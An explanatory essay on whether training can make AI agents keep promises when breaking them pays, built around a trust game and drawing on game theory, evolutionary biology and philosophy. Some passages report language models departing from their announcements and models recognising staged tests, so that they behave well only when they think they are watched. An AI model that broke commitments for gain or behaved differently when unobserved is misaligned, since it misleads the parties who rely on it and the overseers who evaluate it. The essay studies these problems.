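# Can training make AI agents keep commitments when breaking them pays?

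## What would it mean for a commitment to survive an incentive to break it?

A commitment is an undertaking to another party to act in a stated way later, and a promise is a commitment made in words. Commitments matter most when one side has to act first, as when a taxi driver takes a passenger across town before being paid. AI agents, software systems that plan and act with little human supervision, now face the same problem in automated trading, supply chains and negotiation. Most of them run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and are then trained further to shape their behavior. Whether that further training can produce an agent that keeps its commitments when it would gain by breaking them depends partly on what counts as keeping a commitment. A small game makes the problem precise.

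One player, the truster, decides whether to rely on a second player, who has promised to do some work. The payoffs are as follows.

| What happens | Truster gets | Promiser gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truster stays out | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| The truster relies on the promise and the promiser keeps it | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| The truster relies on the promise and the promiser breaks it | 0 | 14 | 14 |

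The game comes from an experiment that the economists Charness and Dufwenberg ran in California with real money, reported in *Promises and Partnership* (2006). In their version, when a promiser did the work, a die roll gave the truster a five-in-six chance of 12 dollars and otherwise nothing, for an average of 10 dollars. A truster who got nothing therefore couldn't tell whether the promiser had broken the promise or the roll had been unlucky.

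Once the truster has relied on the promise, the promiser gains 4 by breaking it. A truster who expects the promiser to care only about its own payoff can see this coming and stays out, because 5 is better than 0. Both then end up with 5 when they could have had 10. So the promiser loses 5 as well, and loses it because it is free to take the extra 4. (The economist Robert Frank built a theory of the moral emotions on roughly this observation.)

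The promise doesn't change the reasoning, at least for selfish players. Economists call it cheap talk, meaning a message that costs nothing to send and binds no one. Charness and Dufwenberg write, "Words alone cannot change the subsequent payoffs."

The 4 is the promiser's local incentive to defect, or the extra payoff an agent would get now by breaking its commitment, with everything else held fixed. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "deception incentive" and gives a general way to calculate it. Assuming all the other players do what they announced, it is the most the agent could get from any action minus what it would get by doing what it announced. In the trust game, that is 14 minus 10. If the incentive is zero, the agent has no temptation to break its promise, and an observer learns very little about the agent from seeing it kept.

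An observer would like to know the agent's disposition, meaning its stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, rather than how it acted once. In *The Philosophy and Psychology of Commitment* (2022), John Michael separates the obligation that a commitment creates from the psychological state of being committed, and points out that the standard philosophical account covers the obligation without explaining why anyone feels moved to honour it. For AI agents, the psychological question is the pressing one. We can ask whether an agent reliably keeps promises without first settling whether a machine can owe anybody anything. In what follows, a keeper is an agent that honours its promise when it would benefit from breaking it, and a breaker is one that does not.

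### Four reasons to keep a promise

An agent that would break a promise whenever it gained by doing so may still keep many promises, because keeping them is sometimes in its interest anyway. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together and are about to leave in separate cars. Susan names a restaurant. If Roberto believes her, he will go there, and once she expects him there, she wants to go too. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing. It works even though nobody enforces it and sending it has no direct effect on what either of them gains. Suppose Susan instead promises to work hard on a joint project where each partner does better by slacking, whatever the other does. This promise isn't self-committing, because making it gives her no reason to keep it.

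Reputation is another reason to keep a promise. A promiser who breaks its word in public may struggle to find partners later, and that loss can easily exceed 4. Promisers may also keep their word because they fear outside enforcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes at length from Thomas Hobbes, who thought "the bonds of words" too weak to hold people without a power that could compel them. In the trust game, any certain fine above 4 would be enough. The parties can sometimes create the penalty themselves. Michael retells a case from the economist Thomas Schelling in which a kidnapper would gladly free his hostage but fears that the hostage will testify. The hostage can promise silence, but no court will enforce that promise for a kidnapper. The hostage might make the promise credible by handing over evidence of a crime he has committed himself, so that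 talking would ruin him too.

In *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, the anthropologist Daniel Fessler and the philosopher Katinka Quintelier call a commitment subjective when the only penalties for abandoning it arise inside the agent, chiefly as unpleasant emotion, and objective when the agent has arranged for the outside world to impose them. They count damage to reputation as an outside penalty, although other writers treat concern for reputation as subjective commitment. They reason that somebody who works for pay is committed, at most, to earning money. By the same logic, an agent that keeps promises in order to look trustworthy is committed to looking trustworthy, and will stop keeping them when its reputation is no longer at stake.

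A record of kept promises is not enough to distinguish an agent that is committed to keeping them from one that would break them if it could benefit without consequences. Both keep their promises as long as doing so benefits them, someone is tracking their record, or breaking a promise carries a penalty. An agent's behaviour depends on its disposition alone only when all three incentives are absent. Most commerce sensibly relies on such incentives, but they belong to the situation, and the next situation may lack them.

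### What counts as breaking a promise

Fidelity, or keeping a promise, is different from honesty. Honesty depends on whether a person's words match what they think when they speak, while fidelity depends on what they do later. In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gives the example of a man who says he intends to avoid alcohol for a year but drinks after a week. If he only stated an intention, he looks inconsistent. If he pledged to abstain, people blame him as untrustworthy because he deliberately raised an expectation in someone else.

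An experiment can distinguish lying from breaking a commitment if it records what the agent planned. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues had language models form a private plan, make a public announcement, and then act. A model lied if its plan contradicted its announcement, whereas one that planned to do as it said and then did something else spoke honestly but broke its word.

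Training an agent only to be candid about its plans would not be enough to get both players in the trust game to 10. If the agent plans to break its promise, it says that it will take the 14, so the truster stays out and each gets 5. Less obviously, the agent might sincerely say that it plans to keep the promise, then work out its best move afresh when its turn comes. Breaking the promise would still earn it 4 more than keeping it.

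Promise-keeping is also easily confused with cooperation. An agent that does the work in the trust game whether or not it promised to is an unconditional cooperator. It will score perfectly on promise-keeping, but its promises carry no information, since it would have done the same without them. An agent that keeps its promises might still take the 14 whenever it has promised nothing, and might refuse to make promises it expects to lose by keeping. Cooperation and promise-keeping can even conflict. Shi and colleagues call a departure from an announcement "altruistic" when it benefits the group without benefiting the agent. Such a departure is cooperative, but the agent has still failed to do what it said.

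Much of the research on AI agents uses social dilemmas, situations in which each party gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect. Many of these experiments involve no promises, so a high rate of cooperation in them doesn't show that agents keep commitments. To learn whether promises affect behavior, an experimenter has to run the same game with and without a promise, and ideally include promises to do something other than cooperate.

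Some departures from a promise are not failures. The least controversial case is release, where the person who received the promise cancels it. Beyond that, Sidgwick found clear agreement only that a promise binds if several conditions hold. It must not have been obtained by force or fraud, or conflict with definite prior obligations, which rules out promises to do wrong. Keeping it must not harm the person it was meant to benefit or demand a disproportionate sacrifice, and circumstances must not have materially changed. If any of these conditions fails, he thought, thoughtful people no longer agree on whether the promise binds. Any such list should also require that the promise can still be kept, which excuses someone who promised to deliver a painting that has since burned.

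Writers disagree about how much a failed condition excuses the promiser. Chwang, in *On Coerced Promises*, argues that a promise made under coercion gives the promiser no additional moral reason to keep it, while Sidgwick reported much disagreement about promises obtained by force or fraud. Sidgwick also thought it hard to say how far a promise binds after a great change in circumstances if the other party refuses to release the promiser. The vaguer conditions are risky for an AI agent, because an agent with something to gain could come to use "circumstances have changed" as an excuse for breaking any commitment. A better offer is in some sense a change in circumstances, but it should not release the agent from its commitment.

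Raw rates of promise-breaking should be read with this in mind. Nine language models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of the scenarios that Shi and colleagues gave them, but that figure includes "win-win" departures, which raised the agent's own payoff and left the group no worse off. The other players might have agreed to some of these if asked. The trust game avoids this ambiguity because the truster has not released the promiser, the work is possible and harms no one, and the only reason to break the promise is the payoff of 4.

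### How developers train language models

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training adjusts the strengths of the connections between these units, called weights, so that the model performs better. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly changes all the weights slightly in whatever direction improves the result. Nobody writes a rule about promises into the network, so any tendency the model has to keep them is in the weights, along with everything else it has learned.

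Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. That writing includes people keeping promises, people breaking them, and much advice on both. Pretraining produces a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical applications. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good responses so that it produces similar ones.

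In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and training makes actions more likely when they earn more reward than average. In one common form, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the first model is trained using those predictions as its score, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production teams usually repeat this process, updating the preference data, safety policies and reward models.

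Another form of training, common for agents, uses a program to check whether the task succeeded. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, developers of such agents often skip the step based on human preferences. The score then depends on the outcome, so a broken promise lowers it only if the program checks for one. *What Broke & Why* also stresses that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes." If a model never keeps a promise it would gain by breaking during training, a bonus for doing so has no effect.

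The attempts may also involve other agents. In self-play, developers train an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) applies this to a single language model that sets problems in one role and solves them in another. In a trust game, self-play would put the same model on both sides, so the partner's willingness to trust would change as the promiser's habits changed.

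### Five tests of survival

Suppose an agent learns to keep its promises in training by some such route. Five changes to the situation would show whether it is disposed to keep them or only has a habit of doing what was rewarded.

The first is to make the breach unobserved, so that no partner, bystander or enforcer will learn of it. The die in the original experiment partly achieved this. It is harder to achieve with language models, because the agent must also believe that it is unobserved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves well in a temptation it recognises as staged, the test doesn't show how it would behave if it believed no one was watching.

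An agent may also wait until the last round to break a promise, when it has no later cooperation to lose. For example, a breaker might play the trust game twice with a truster who will come back only if the breaker kept its first promise. Breaking the first promise earns 14 and then 5, for a total of 19. Keeping both promises earns 20, and keeping the first but breaking the second earns 24. The breaker's best plan therefore includes keeping a promise, so an experimenter who looked only at the first round would mistake it for a keeper. The last round is an informative test only if the agent knows it is the last.

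Testing an agent at higher stakes than it faced in training shows how strongly it is disposed to keep its commitments. For example, an agent might act as though breaking a promise reduced its payoff by 6. If keeping the promise pays 10 and breaking it pays 14, the agent gains only 4 by breaking it, so it keeps its word, and would go on doing so through a million rounds of training at those payoffs. If breaking pays 17, the gain is 7 and the agent defects. Most people who keep their promises would presumably also break them for a large enough gain, so whether a commitment survives is a matter of degree. It is fairer to raise the payoff for breaking the promise than to make keeping it ruinous, because at some point a ruinous promise fails Sidgwick's condition about disproportionate sacrifice, and it is no longer clear that the agent ought to keep it.

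A commitment may also have to survive in an unfamiliar setting. An agent trained on the trust game may have learned to keep its word, or it may have learned to pick the option that the game labels as work. Both lead to the same behaviour until someone changes the labels, or until the agent emails a supplier that it will hold a price until Friday and a better offer arrives on Thursday. Researchers use the term "transfer" when trained behaviour appears in situations unlike those in training.

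The last test is whether the agent still keeps its commitments after further training on something else. For example, training it to write better code changes the same weights that hold its tendency to keep promises, so a developer may weaken that tendency without meaning to or noticing. Because developers update their models repeatedly, an agent in ordinary use is likely to face this test even if nobody sets it deliberately.

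## Why could it pay to be unable to break a promise?

In the trust game, the promiser would end up 5 better off if the other player could see that it was unable to break its word and take the 14. Thomas Schelling built much of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) on the idea that a party to a bargain can gain by giving up options, so long as the other side knows it has given them up. For example, a general who burns the bridge behind the army can no longer retreat, so an enemy who sees the smoke has to expect a fight to the end.

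People usually have no external way to bind themselves to a promise. The hostage in Schelling's kidnapping story had a crime to confess, but Ridley (1996), in *Virtue is a grace*, doubts that many hostages have done anything as bad as kidnapping. In ordinary life, people who want to be trusted need a commitment device they already have.

### Guilt as a commitment device

Robert Frank proposes that emotions help people bind themselves to actions that will later look unattractive. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, starts with blushing. A blush can give away a lie, which is embarrassing at the time, but being known as a blusher is a great advantage wherever a deal depends on trust. Frank asks whether homo economicus, the selfish calculator of economic theory, would want a conscience if he could choose what to want. He answers with a model in which people's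 tastes are not fixed in advance. The tastes that emerge help people bind themselves in this way, and they differ sharply from those that economists usually assume.

Frank's book *Passions Within Reason* (1988) applies the idea to guilt, anger, love and other emotions. In one example, which Ridley retells, two friends are thinking of opening a restaurant. One will cook and the other will keep the books, and each could easily cheat the other. If both were purely selfish, they would see this and never open. They can go ahead if each would feel too guilty to cheat and can tell that the other would too.

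In the trust game, if breaking its promise would make the promiser feel guilt as bad as losing 6, the guilt would outweigh the 4 it would gain. A truster who can see this relies on the promise, and both get 10. The promiser never feels the guilt, because it keeps its promise, and it gets 5 more than it would if it felt no guilt about breaking promises.

In Frank's theory, having a conscience benefits a person on average, even though some of the acts it leads to never do. For example, someone who would feel guilty about not tipping leaves a tip in a restaurant she will never revisit, although she gets nothing back for it. Ridley raises the objection that a conscience that benefits its owner is only far-sighted selfishness. But someone who was merely selfish and far-sighted would work out that this tip earns her nothing and keep the money.

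Real guilt depends partly on what other people know. Ridley also describes the biologist Robert Trivers's view that guilt serves to repair relationships after a cheat is exposed, and notes that people are more likely to make amends once others know what they did. Human guilt may therefore combine an inner penalty with a concern for reputation. Experiments on guilt aversion try to separate the two.

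### How well must others recognise a keeper?

Guilt gives a keeper no advantage if nobody can see it. Trusters treat a keeper who looks just like a breaker the same way they treat the breaker, and the keeper earns 10 where the breaker earns 14. The payoffs determine how well trusters must tell the two apart for guilt to be an advantage.

Suppose a truster recognises a breaker and stays out with probability *d*, and mistakes a keeper for a breaker and stays out with probability *m*. A breaker gets 5 with probability *d* and 14 otherwise, for an average of 14 − 9*d*. A keeper gets 5 with probability *m* and 10 otherwise, for an average of 10 − 5*m*. Keepers therefore do better than breakers when 9*d* − 5*m* is greater than 4.

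| Breakers recognised (*d*) | Keepers mistaken for breakers (*m*) | Breaker's average | Keeper's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 14 | 10 |
| 50% | 50% | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 9.5 | 10 |
| 60% | 20% | 8.6 | 9 |
| 60% | 30% | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 0% | 5 | 10 |

Keepers come out ahead if trusters recognise more than four in nine breakers and never misjudge a keeper. Turning away keepers and breakers at the same rate doesn't help, because breakers stay ahead at every rate below 100%. Even if trusters recognise 60% of breakers, keepers lose their advantage when trusters misjudge more than 28% of keepers.

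The condition gets harder to meet as the temptation grows. If breaking the promise paid 20 instead of 14, trusters who never mistook a keeper for a breaker would have to catch more than two-thirds of breakers. If it paid 50, they would have to catch about 89%. A conscience that benefits its owner in everyday dealings may therefore be a disadvantage when temptations are rare but enormous, unless people scrutinize each other much more closely when the stakes are high.

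### Why breakers don't die out

Scrutinising people takes time and effort, which Frank's theory takes into account. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* cites his argument that natural selection will favour more scrutiny the more people stand to lose from meeting cheats. It follows that scrutiny should decline where cheats are rare, and cheating then becomes advantageous again.

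Suppose a truster can pay 1 to find out for certain whether a promiser is a keeper. If almost all promisers are keepers, checking isn't worth the price, so trusters rely on everyone. Breakers then earn 14 while keepers earn 10, and breakers become more common, either because they leave more offspring or because others copy them. Once keepers make up less than 80% of promisers, checking is worth the price. If every truster checks, breakers earn 5 while keepers still earn 10, and keepers become more common again. The population settles at 80% keepers, where a truster averages 8 with or without the check. It stays there if four in nine trusters check, because a breaker then averages 10, the same as a keeper.

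Friedman's *The Rational Bully* describes the same feedback in the job market. If every worker were honest, employers would have no reason to check, and a moderately competent liar could earn the higher wage that honest workers command and steal as well. Living Economics, a teaching site that summarises Frank's account, adds that the high payoffs of consistently honest people leave defectors room to exploit them.

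Lowering the cost of a check from 1 to 0.5 moves the balance from 80% keepers to 90%, which is one reason to care whether software agents could inspect each other's code. But if a check costs 1 and fewer than 20% of promisers are keepers, neither checking nor trusting is worth it for the truster. Everyone stays out, keepers and breakers both earn 5, and keepers have no advantage that could make them more common. The argument explains how a conscience can survive in a population where it is already common, but not how it got started.

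### Commitment without repeated play or relatives

Biologists usually give two other explanations for cooperation. Relatives help one another because they share genes, and individuals who meet repeatedly can reward help and punish cheating. Matthijs van Veelen, who studies evolution and behaviour at the University of Amsterdam, argues in a Cambridge University Press blog post, *The key to the evolution of morality* (2021), that these explanations don't fit humans well. Hunter-gatherer groups are structured much like those of other primates, and many species interact repeatedly, so neither kinship nor repeated interaction explains why human cooperation goes so much further. The post presents a review he wrote with Aslıhan Akdeniz and credits the main idea to Frank's 1988 book.

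Akdeniz and van Veelen use a trust game in which the truster has 3 euros and can hand them to a second player, which doubles them to 6. The second player can then send back 0, 2, 4 or 6. A selfish second player sends back nothing, so a truster who anticipates this keeps the 3. If the second player is firmly committed to returning 4, and the truster knows it, the truster hands over the money. The truster then ends up with 4 instead of 3, and the second player with 2 instead of nothing.

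Although returning 4 makes the second player poorer once the money has arrived, being committed to returning it makes that player richer, because the first player would not otherwise have sent the money. The whole gain arises within one game, so the two need never meet again. It also goes to the committed player rather than to another carrier of the same genes, so natural selection can favour the trait among complete strangers. Commitment can help even a player who is stuck with one partner, because it changes what that partner does, and it helps more where trusters can choose whom to deal with.

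The mathematical part of their work concerns the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. In the model, strategies that earn more than average become more common. If proposers cannot see how small an offer a given responder would accept, responders who accept lower offers never do worse than those who hold out for more, and offers fall towards the minimum. If proposers can see this perfectly, they do best by meeting each responder's demand, and demands rise. The two versions differ only in whether proposers can see which offers a responder is committed to rejecting.

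A committed responder in that game gains exactly what the proposer loses. Akdeniz and van Veelen compare the responder to a mafia boss who destroys businesses that don't pay enough protection money. Carrying out the threat hurts the boss too, but being known to do so is very profitable. In a milder example from Frank's book, a farmer's temper deters a neighbour from letting cattle stray into his wheat, even though a lawsuit would cost the farmer more than the damage. Whatever lets an agent bind itself to a promise might also let it bind itself to a threat.

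People in experiments do return money, seemingly not just out of general kindness. In a 2004 study by the economist James Cox, people sent back more when a truster had chosen to send them the money than when they received similar sums that the truster had not chosen to send. A general preference for equal shares would have produced the same behaviour in both cases. Nobody in the study had promised anything, though, so the result concerns cooperation rather than promise-keeping. Frank suggested that a promise can trigger the commitment.

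Another explanation for such behaviour is that our ancestors so rarely met anyone only once that people never learned to treat single encounters differently. Akdeniz and van Veelen reply that people in experiments adjust quite accurately to how likely another round is, so they can evidently tell the difference. Their own account is also incomplete, because they set aside how anyone could make such a commitment credible. They take the fact that people reward trust as a sign that a way to do this evolved. That inference would be much safer with direct evidence that people can recognise who is committed.

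### Can people tell who will cooperate?

Frank looked for such evidence with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in 1993. Their experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earned 2 dollars if both cooperated and 1 dollar if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 3 dollars and the cooperator earned nothing. According to *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016), 99 strangers talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that the game would follow. Each then predicted what the other two would do, and the 198 predictions were more accurate than chance.

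How impressive that is depends on how many people cooperate anyway. If three-quarters of players cooperate, someone who always predicts cooperation will be right three-quarters of the time, even if they can't tell who will cooperate. In a later study by Sparks and colleagues, players who already knew each other predicted correctly 70% of the time, less than the 74.5% expected by chance.

To get around this, Sparks and colleagues used an odds ratio, which divides the odds that a guesser predicts cooperation from someone who cooperates by the odds that they predict it from someone who defects. A ratio of 1 means the guesses carry no information. The team ran three new studies and combined them with the 1993 experiment and two replications by other teams. Their first study found no effect, with a ratio of 0.90. The ratios were 2.19 in the second, 4.00 in the third, and 2.58 in data from a replication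 by the economist Jeannette Brosig. The pooled ratio was 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. So people probably can predict who will cooperate, but not well, and they expect cooperation too often.

With the same skill, trusters in the trust game would have to reject more than four-fifths of breakers, and with them about two-thirds of keepers, before a conscience became an advantage. If they rejected only half of breakers, a ratio of 2.19 implies that they would also reject about 31% of keepers, and breakers would average 9.5 while keepers averaged 8.4. With a ratio of 4, keepers would be slightly ahead when trusters rejected 60% of breakers. But the study that found a ratio of 4 was also the one in which players learned each other's decisions, so some cooperators may have been protecting their reputations.

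This calculation is rough, and it probably slightly underestimates how well keepers do, because people seldom choose a business partner after one short conversation with a stranger. Sparks and colleagues found some evidence that players were more confident when they were right, so a truster who acted only on confident judgements might do better than the averages suggest. Frank and his co-authors expected accuracy to improve with smaller groups and longer conversations, and the one study that found no effect used the largest groups. On the other hand, the experiments may not isolate disposition at all. After talking for half an hour with students from the same university, players may well have felt that their choices could have consequences outside the laboratory, whatever the experimenter had told them.

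In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), 105 students chatted in same-sex groups of three for ten minutes and only then learned that they would play a game. Each player could keep 3 dollars or transfer them to a partner, who received double. Players transferred the money in 66% of their decisions. Their guesses about whether the others would do so were no better than chance, even though each correct guess earned a dollar. People who later watched the conversations on video without knowing about the game were more accurate, but reliably so only about participants of the opposite sex. Viewers who knew about the game did no better than the players.

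Manson and colleagues also checked four gestures that a team led by the psychologist David DeSteno had linked to selfish choices: crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the hands and touching the face. In DeSteno's experiments, people expected less generosity even from a humanoid robot when it made those movements. In Manson's conversations, the gestures did not predict who would defect or whom others suspected.

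These results conflict less than they seem to. In the 1993 experiment people could make promises about the game, so their partners had a particular promise to judge. Manson and colleagues call that task liar detection and distinguish it from spotting defectors in ordinary conversation. Their result counts against the idea that a cooperative disposition shows in a person's general manner. It is weaker evidence on whether people can judge a promise as someone makes it, which is what the truster has to do. The replication by Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt comes closest to testing that. Players who smiled more while promising to cooperate were more likely to cooperate than players who showed contempt.

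### Could breakers learn to look like keepers?

If trusters rely on some sign of a conscience, a breaker who can fake it earns the 14. If trusters recognise 60% of breakers and mistake 20% of keepers for breakers, keepers earn slightly more on average. But if breakers get better at faking the sign, so that trusters recognise only 50% of them, breakers average 9.5 and keepers 9.

Frank responds that the signs are hard to fake because the emotion that motivates the behaviour also produces the display. Most people can't blush or stop blushing at will. Friedman similarly argues that, since most of us are poor liars, the easiest way to seem honest is to be honest. Manson and colleagues explain why this may only postpone the problem. If a display is hard to copy, any mutation that makes copying easy will benefit defectors greatly, especially when people trust the display, so it should spread.

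Trusters can adapt too, because in a population of mimics, a truster who finds a better sign benefits from it. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* points out that the resulting arms race could end in a standoff but doesn't have to, because investment in deception should grow with the gains from successful cheating, just as investment in scrutiny grows with the losses. Akdeniz and van Veelen expect a permanent struggle, because fakes can spread when everyone is committed, and individuals who can prove their commitment can spread when nobody else is committed. Manson and colleagues cite theoretical work on such arms races in which cooperation is common and exploitation rare, so the objection doesn't make commitment impossible. But a sign that is reliable now may not stay reliable, so trusters have to keep investing in scrutiny.

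### Is it rational to keep the promise when the time comes?

Even if trusters can recognize promise-keepers perfectly, we still need to explain why a promiser would keep its word once the truster has relied on it, when it could take the 14 by breaking its promise. Guilt is enough to make an agent that feels it keep the promise. The philosopher David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), tried to show that reason alone could be enough.

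Gauthier contrasts two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always picks the act with the best consequences for itself. A constrained maximiser cooperates with those it expects to cooperate in return, as long as it expects to do better than if nobody cooperated. Otherwise it defects. Gauthier assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, though not perfectly. If they are translucent enough, constrained maximisers find willing partners and end up better off. This is the recognition condition again, and it depends on the payoffs and the rate of mistakes in the same way. Gauthier then concludes that if it is rational to adopt the disposition, it is also rational to do what it recommends, including passing up the extra 4.

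Critics have mostly objected to that last step. Derek Parfit had already described a case against it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber threatens to hurt a man's children unless he opens his safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while. Because he can no longer respond sensibly to the threats, the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug was rational, but it would be odd to call the raving that follows rational too. Similarly, becoming a promise-keeper might be best for the promiser even if each act of keeping a disadvantageous promise, judged on its own, is a mistake.

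Threats are a difficult case for Gauthier's original principle. Someone might gain by being disposed to carry out a terrible threat, because people who know about the disposition usually give in. If one day somebody doesn't, the principle seems to imply that carrying out the threat is rational, even if it ruins everyone involved. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier narrowed the principle so that following through on a commitment is rational only if the agent still does better than if it had never made the commitment. The keeper meets this condition because it gets 10 instead of 5, but an agent whose threat has failed doesn't, because it would have been better off never threatening.

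That gives a more sensible result, but it won't persuade anyone who sided with Parfit. When the promiser's turn comes, it can only choose between 10 and 14, so the critic asks why a comparison with 5 should still matter. Gauthier answers that an agent should judge whole plans and then stick to them. The critic replies that an agent can only judge the choice it still has. Neither side has an argument that the other must accept.

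The disagreement matters for building an agent that keeps its word. An agent that counts a breach as a loss of 6 prefers to keep its promise when the time comes, so it could agree fully with Parfit and still do the work. An agent that wants only its own payoff, and keeps promises because it accepts Gauthier's reasoning, must still accept that reasoning when finding a flaw in it would earn the agent 4.

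## Can reputation or contracts keep promises without an inner disposition?

In Frank's theory, a promiser keeps its word because breaking it would feel bad. Reputation and contracts can work even on a promiser that feels nothing, because they change what it earns.

### Helping people who have helped others

Biologists use the term indirect reciprocity for cooperation that lasts because third parties treat people according to their reputation. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled it with a donation game. In each round, a donor and a recipient are paired at random. The donor can give up an amount *c* so that the recipient gains a larger amount *b*, or do nothing. The two will almost certainly never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour. Every player has an image score, which rises by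 one when they help and falls by one when they refuse. Donors can see the recipient's score before deciding.

In one simulation, 100 players started with a random mix of strategies, from helping everyone to helping no one. Each act of help took 0.1 from the helper's payoff and added 1 to the recipient's. Players had 2.5 interactions each on average, and those who earned more had more offspring. After 166 generations, the only strategy left was to help anyone with a score of at least 0. When offspring sometimes mutated, cooperation came and went in endless cycles. While there were no defectors to punish, players who helped everyone did as well as those who checked scores, so their numbers could drift upwards until defectors had enough of them to exploit.

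Donors can discriminate only if they know something about the recipient. Suppose they know a recipient's last decision as a donor with probability *q*, and help anyone they know nothing about. A player who refuses to help saves *c*. Before its next turn as a donor, it can expect to be a recipient about once, and with probability *q* the donor it meets will know about the refusal and withhold *b*. The expected loss from refusing is therefore about *qb*, so cooperation can be stable only if *q* is greater than *c*/*b*.

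The game must also last long enough for a bad record to matter. Nowak and Sigmund calculate that the average number of rounds has to exceed (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*), where *b* is the benefit to the recipient, *c* is the cost to the donor, and *q* is the probability that the donor knows the recipient's record. If the benefit is ten times the cost, the threshold is 1.2 rounds when donors know everyone's record and 3 rounds when they know one record in five. If they know fewer than one in ten, no number of rounds is enough. Cooperation is also harder to sustain in large groups. When about ten bystanders saw each decision, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20 but only 18% in groups of 100.

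Players in the donation game make no promises, so the model explains cooperation rather than promise-keeping. It applies to promises to the extent that breaking one damages the promiser's record the way refusing to help damages a player's record in the game.

### When punishing a cheat looks like cheating

Nowak and Sigmund themselves pointed out that image scoring lowers the score of anyone who punishes a person for not helping. Suppose Ana has refused to help someone who deserved it, and Ben is now asked to help Ana. If Ben refuses, his own score falls, and the next donor may turn him away, even though the system relies on him to refuse. A selfish Ben would help Ana to protect his score, and if everyone does the same, nobody punishes Ana. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later models showed that image scoring can't keep cooperation stable once people sometimes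 fail to help by mistake.

The economist Robert Sugden had already described a better rule, known as standing, in 1986. Under this rule, people lose their good standing only by refusing to help someone in good standing, so Ben can turn Ana away without losing his. Ohtsuki and Iwasa later searched systematically for norms that sustain cooperation despite errors, and found eight, known as the "leading eight". Under all eight, helping a good person earns a good reputation, refusing to help one earns a bad reputation, and a good person can refuse to help a bad one and still be considered good. The norms differ in the reputation they assign to anyone who helps a bad person, and to a bad person who refuses to help another bad person.

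These norms work well when everyone has the same opinion of everyone else, as if a central authority published the reputations. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that people who judge for themselves will sometimes disagree, and that the disagreements can multiply. Suppose Cara hasn't heard what Ana did. When Ben refuses to help Ana, Cara takes him for a cheat and later refuses to help him. Everyone who knows about Ana still thinks well of Ben, so they think badly of Cara.

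In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018), Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues tested the leading eight under these conditions. Most became unstable when players sometimes misperceived what others had done. Even when one of the eight evolved, frequent errors could reduce cooperation considerably. Josef Tkadlec, a member of the team, said in *Communication is key for cooperation in society, study finds* that under some of the norms a single disagreement could split the population into two polarised groups.

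One partial remedy is for people to give each other graded scores instead of sorting each other into good and bad. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* reports that this can make cooperation stable again. Another is to publish one shared record, as an online marketplace could do for the agents that trade on it. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) identifies exactly which norms are stable when assessments are public, even if some assessments are mistaken.

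Promises make an agent's behavior easier to judge, because observers can compare what it said with what it did. But observers also need to know whether the other party released the agent from its promise or broke its own side of the bargain first. Like image scoring, a record that lists only broken promises doesn't show whether the agent was justified.

### How often must a breach come to light?

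Suppose a promiser plays the trust game with a series of trusters. After each round, another follows with probability *δ*, the continuation probability. If the promiser breaks its word, later trusters find out with probability *q*, and if they do, they never rely on the promiser.

Breaking the promise gains the promiser 4 now. If the breach comes to light, the promiser gets 5 instead of 10 in every later round, so the expected loss is 5*q* per round. On average there are *δ*/(1 − *δ*) later rounds, so keeping the promise leaves the promiser better off if 5*qδ*/(1 − *δ*) is greater than 4, or equivalently if *δ* is greater than 4/(4 + 5*q*).

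| Chance that a breach becomes known (*q*) | Continuation probability needed (*δ*) | Later rounds expected at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.44 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| 25% | 0.76 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 8 |

If every breach becomes known, even a selfish promiser needs a continuation probability of only 4/9 to make keeping its word worthwhile. If only one breach in ten becomes known, it needs to expect at least eight more rounds. A larger temptation also raises the required probability. If breaking the promise paid 50 instead of 14, the continuation probability would have to be at least 0.89 even if every breach became known.

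These figures assume that trusters never forgive. If they stay away for only one round after discovering a breach, the promiser loses at most 5 from that breach, and *q* has to be above 0.8 however long the game continues. This is again Nowak and Sigmund's condition, where the cost of keeping the promise is 4 and the benefit of being trusted is 5.

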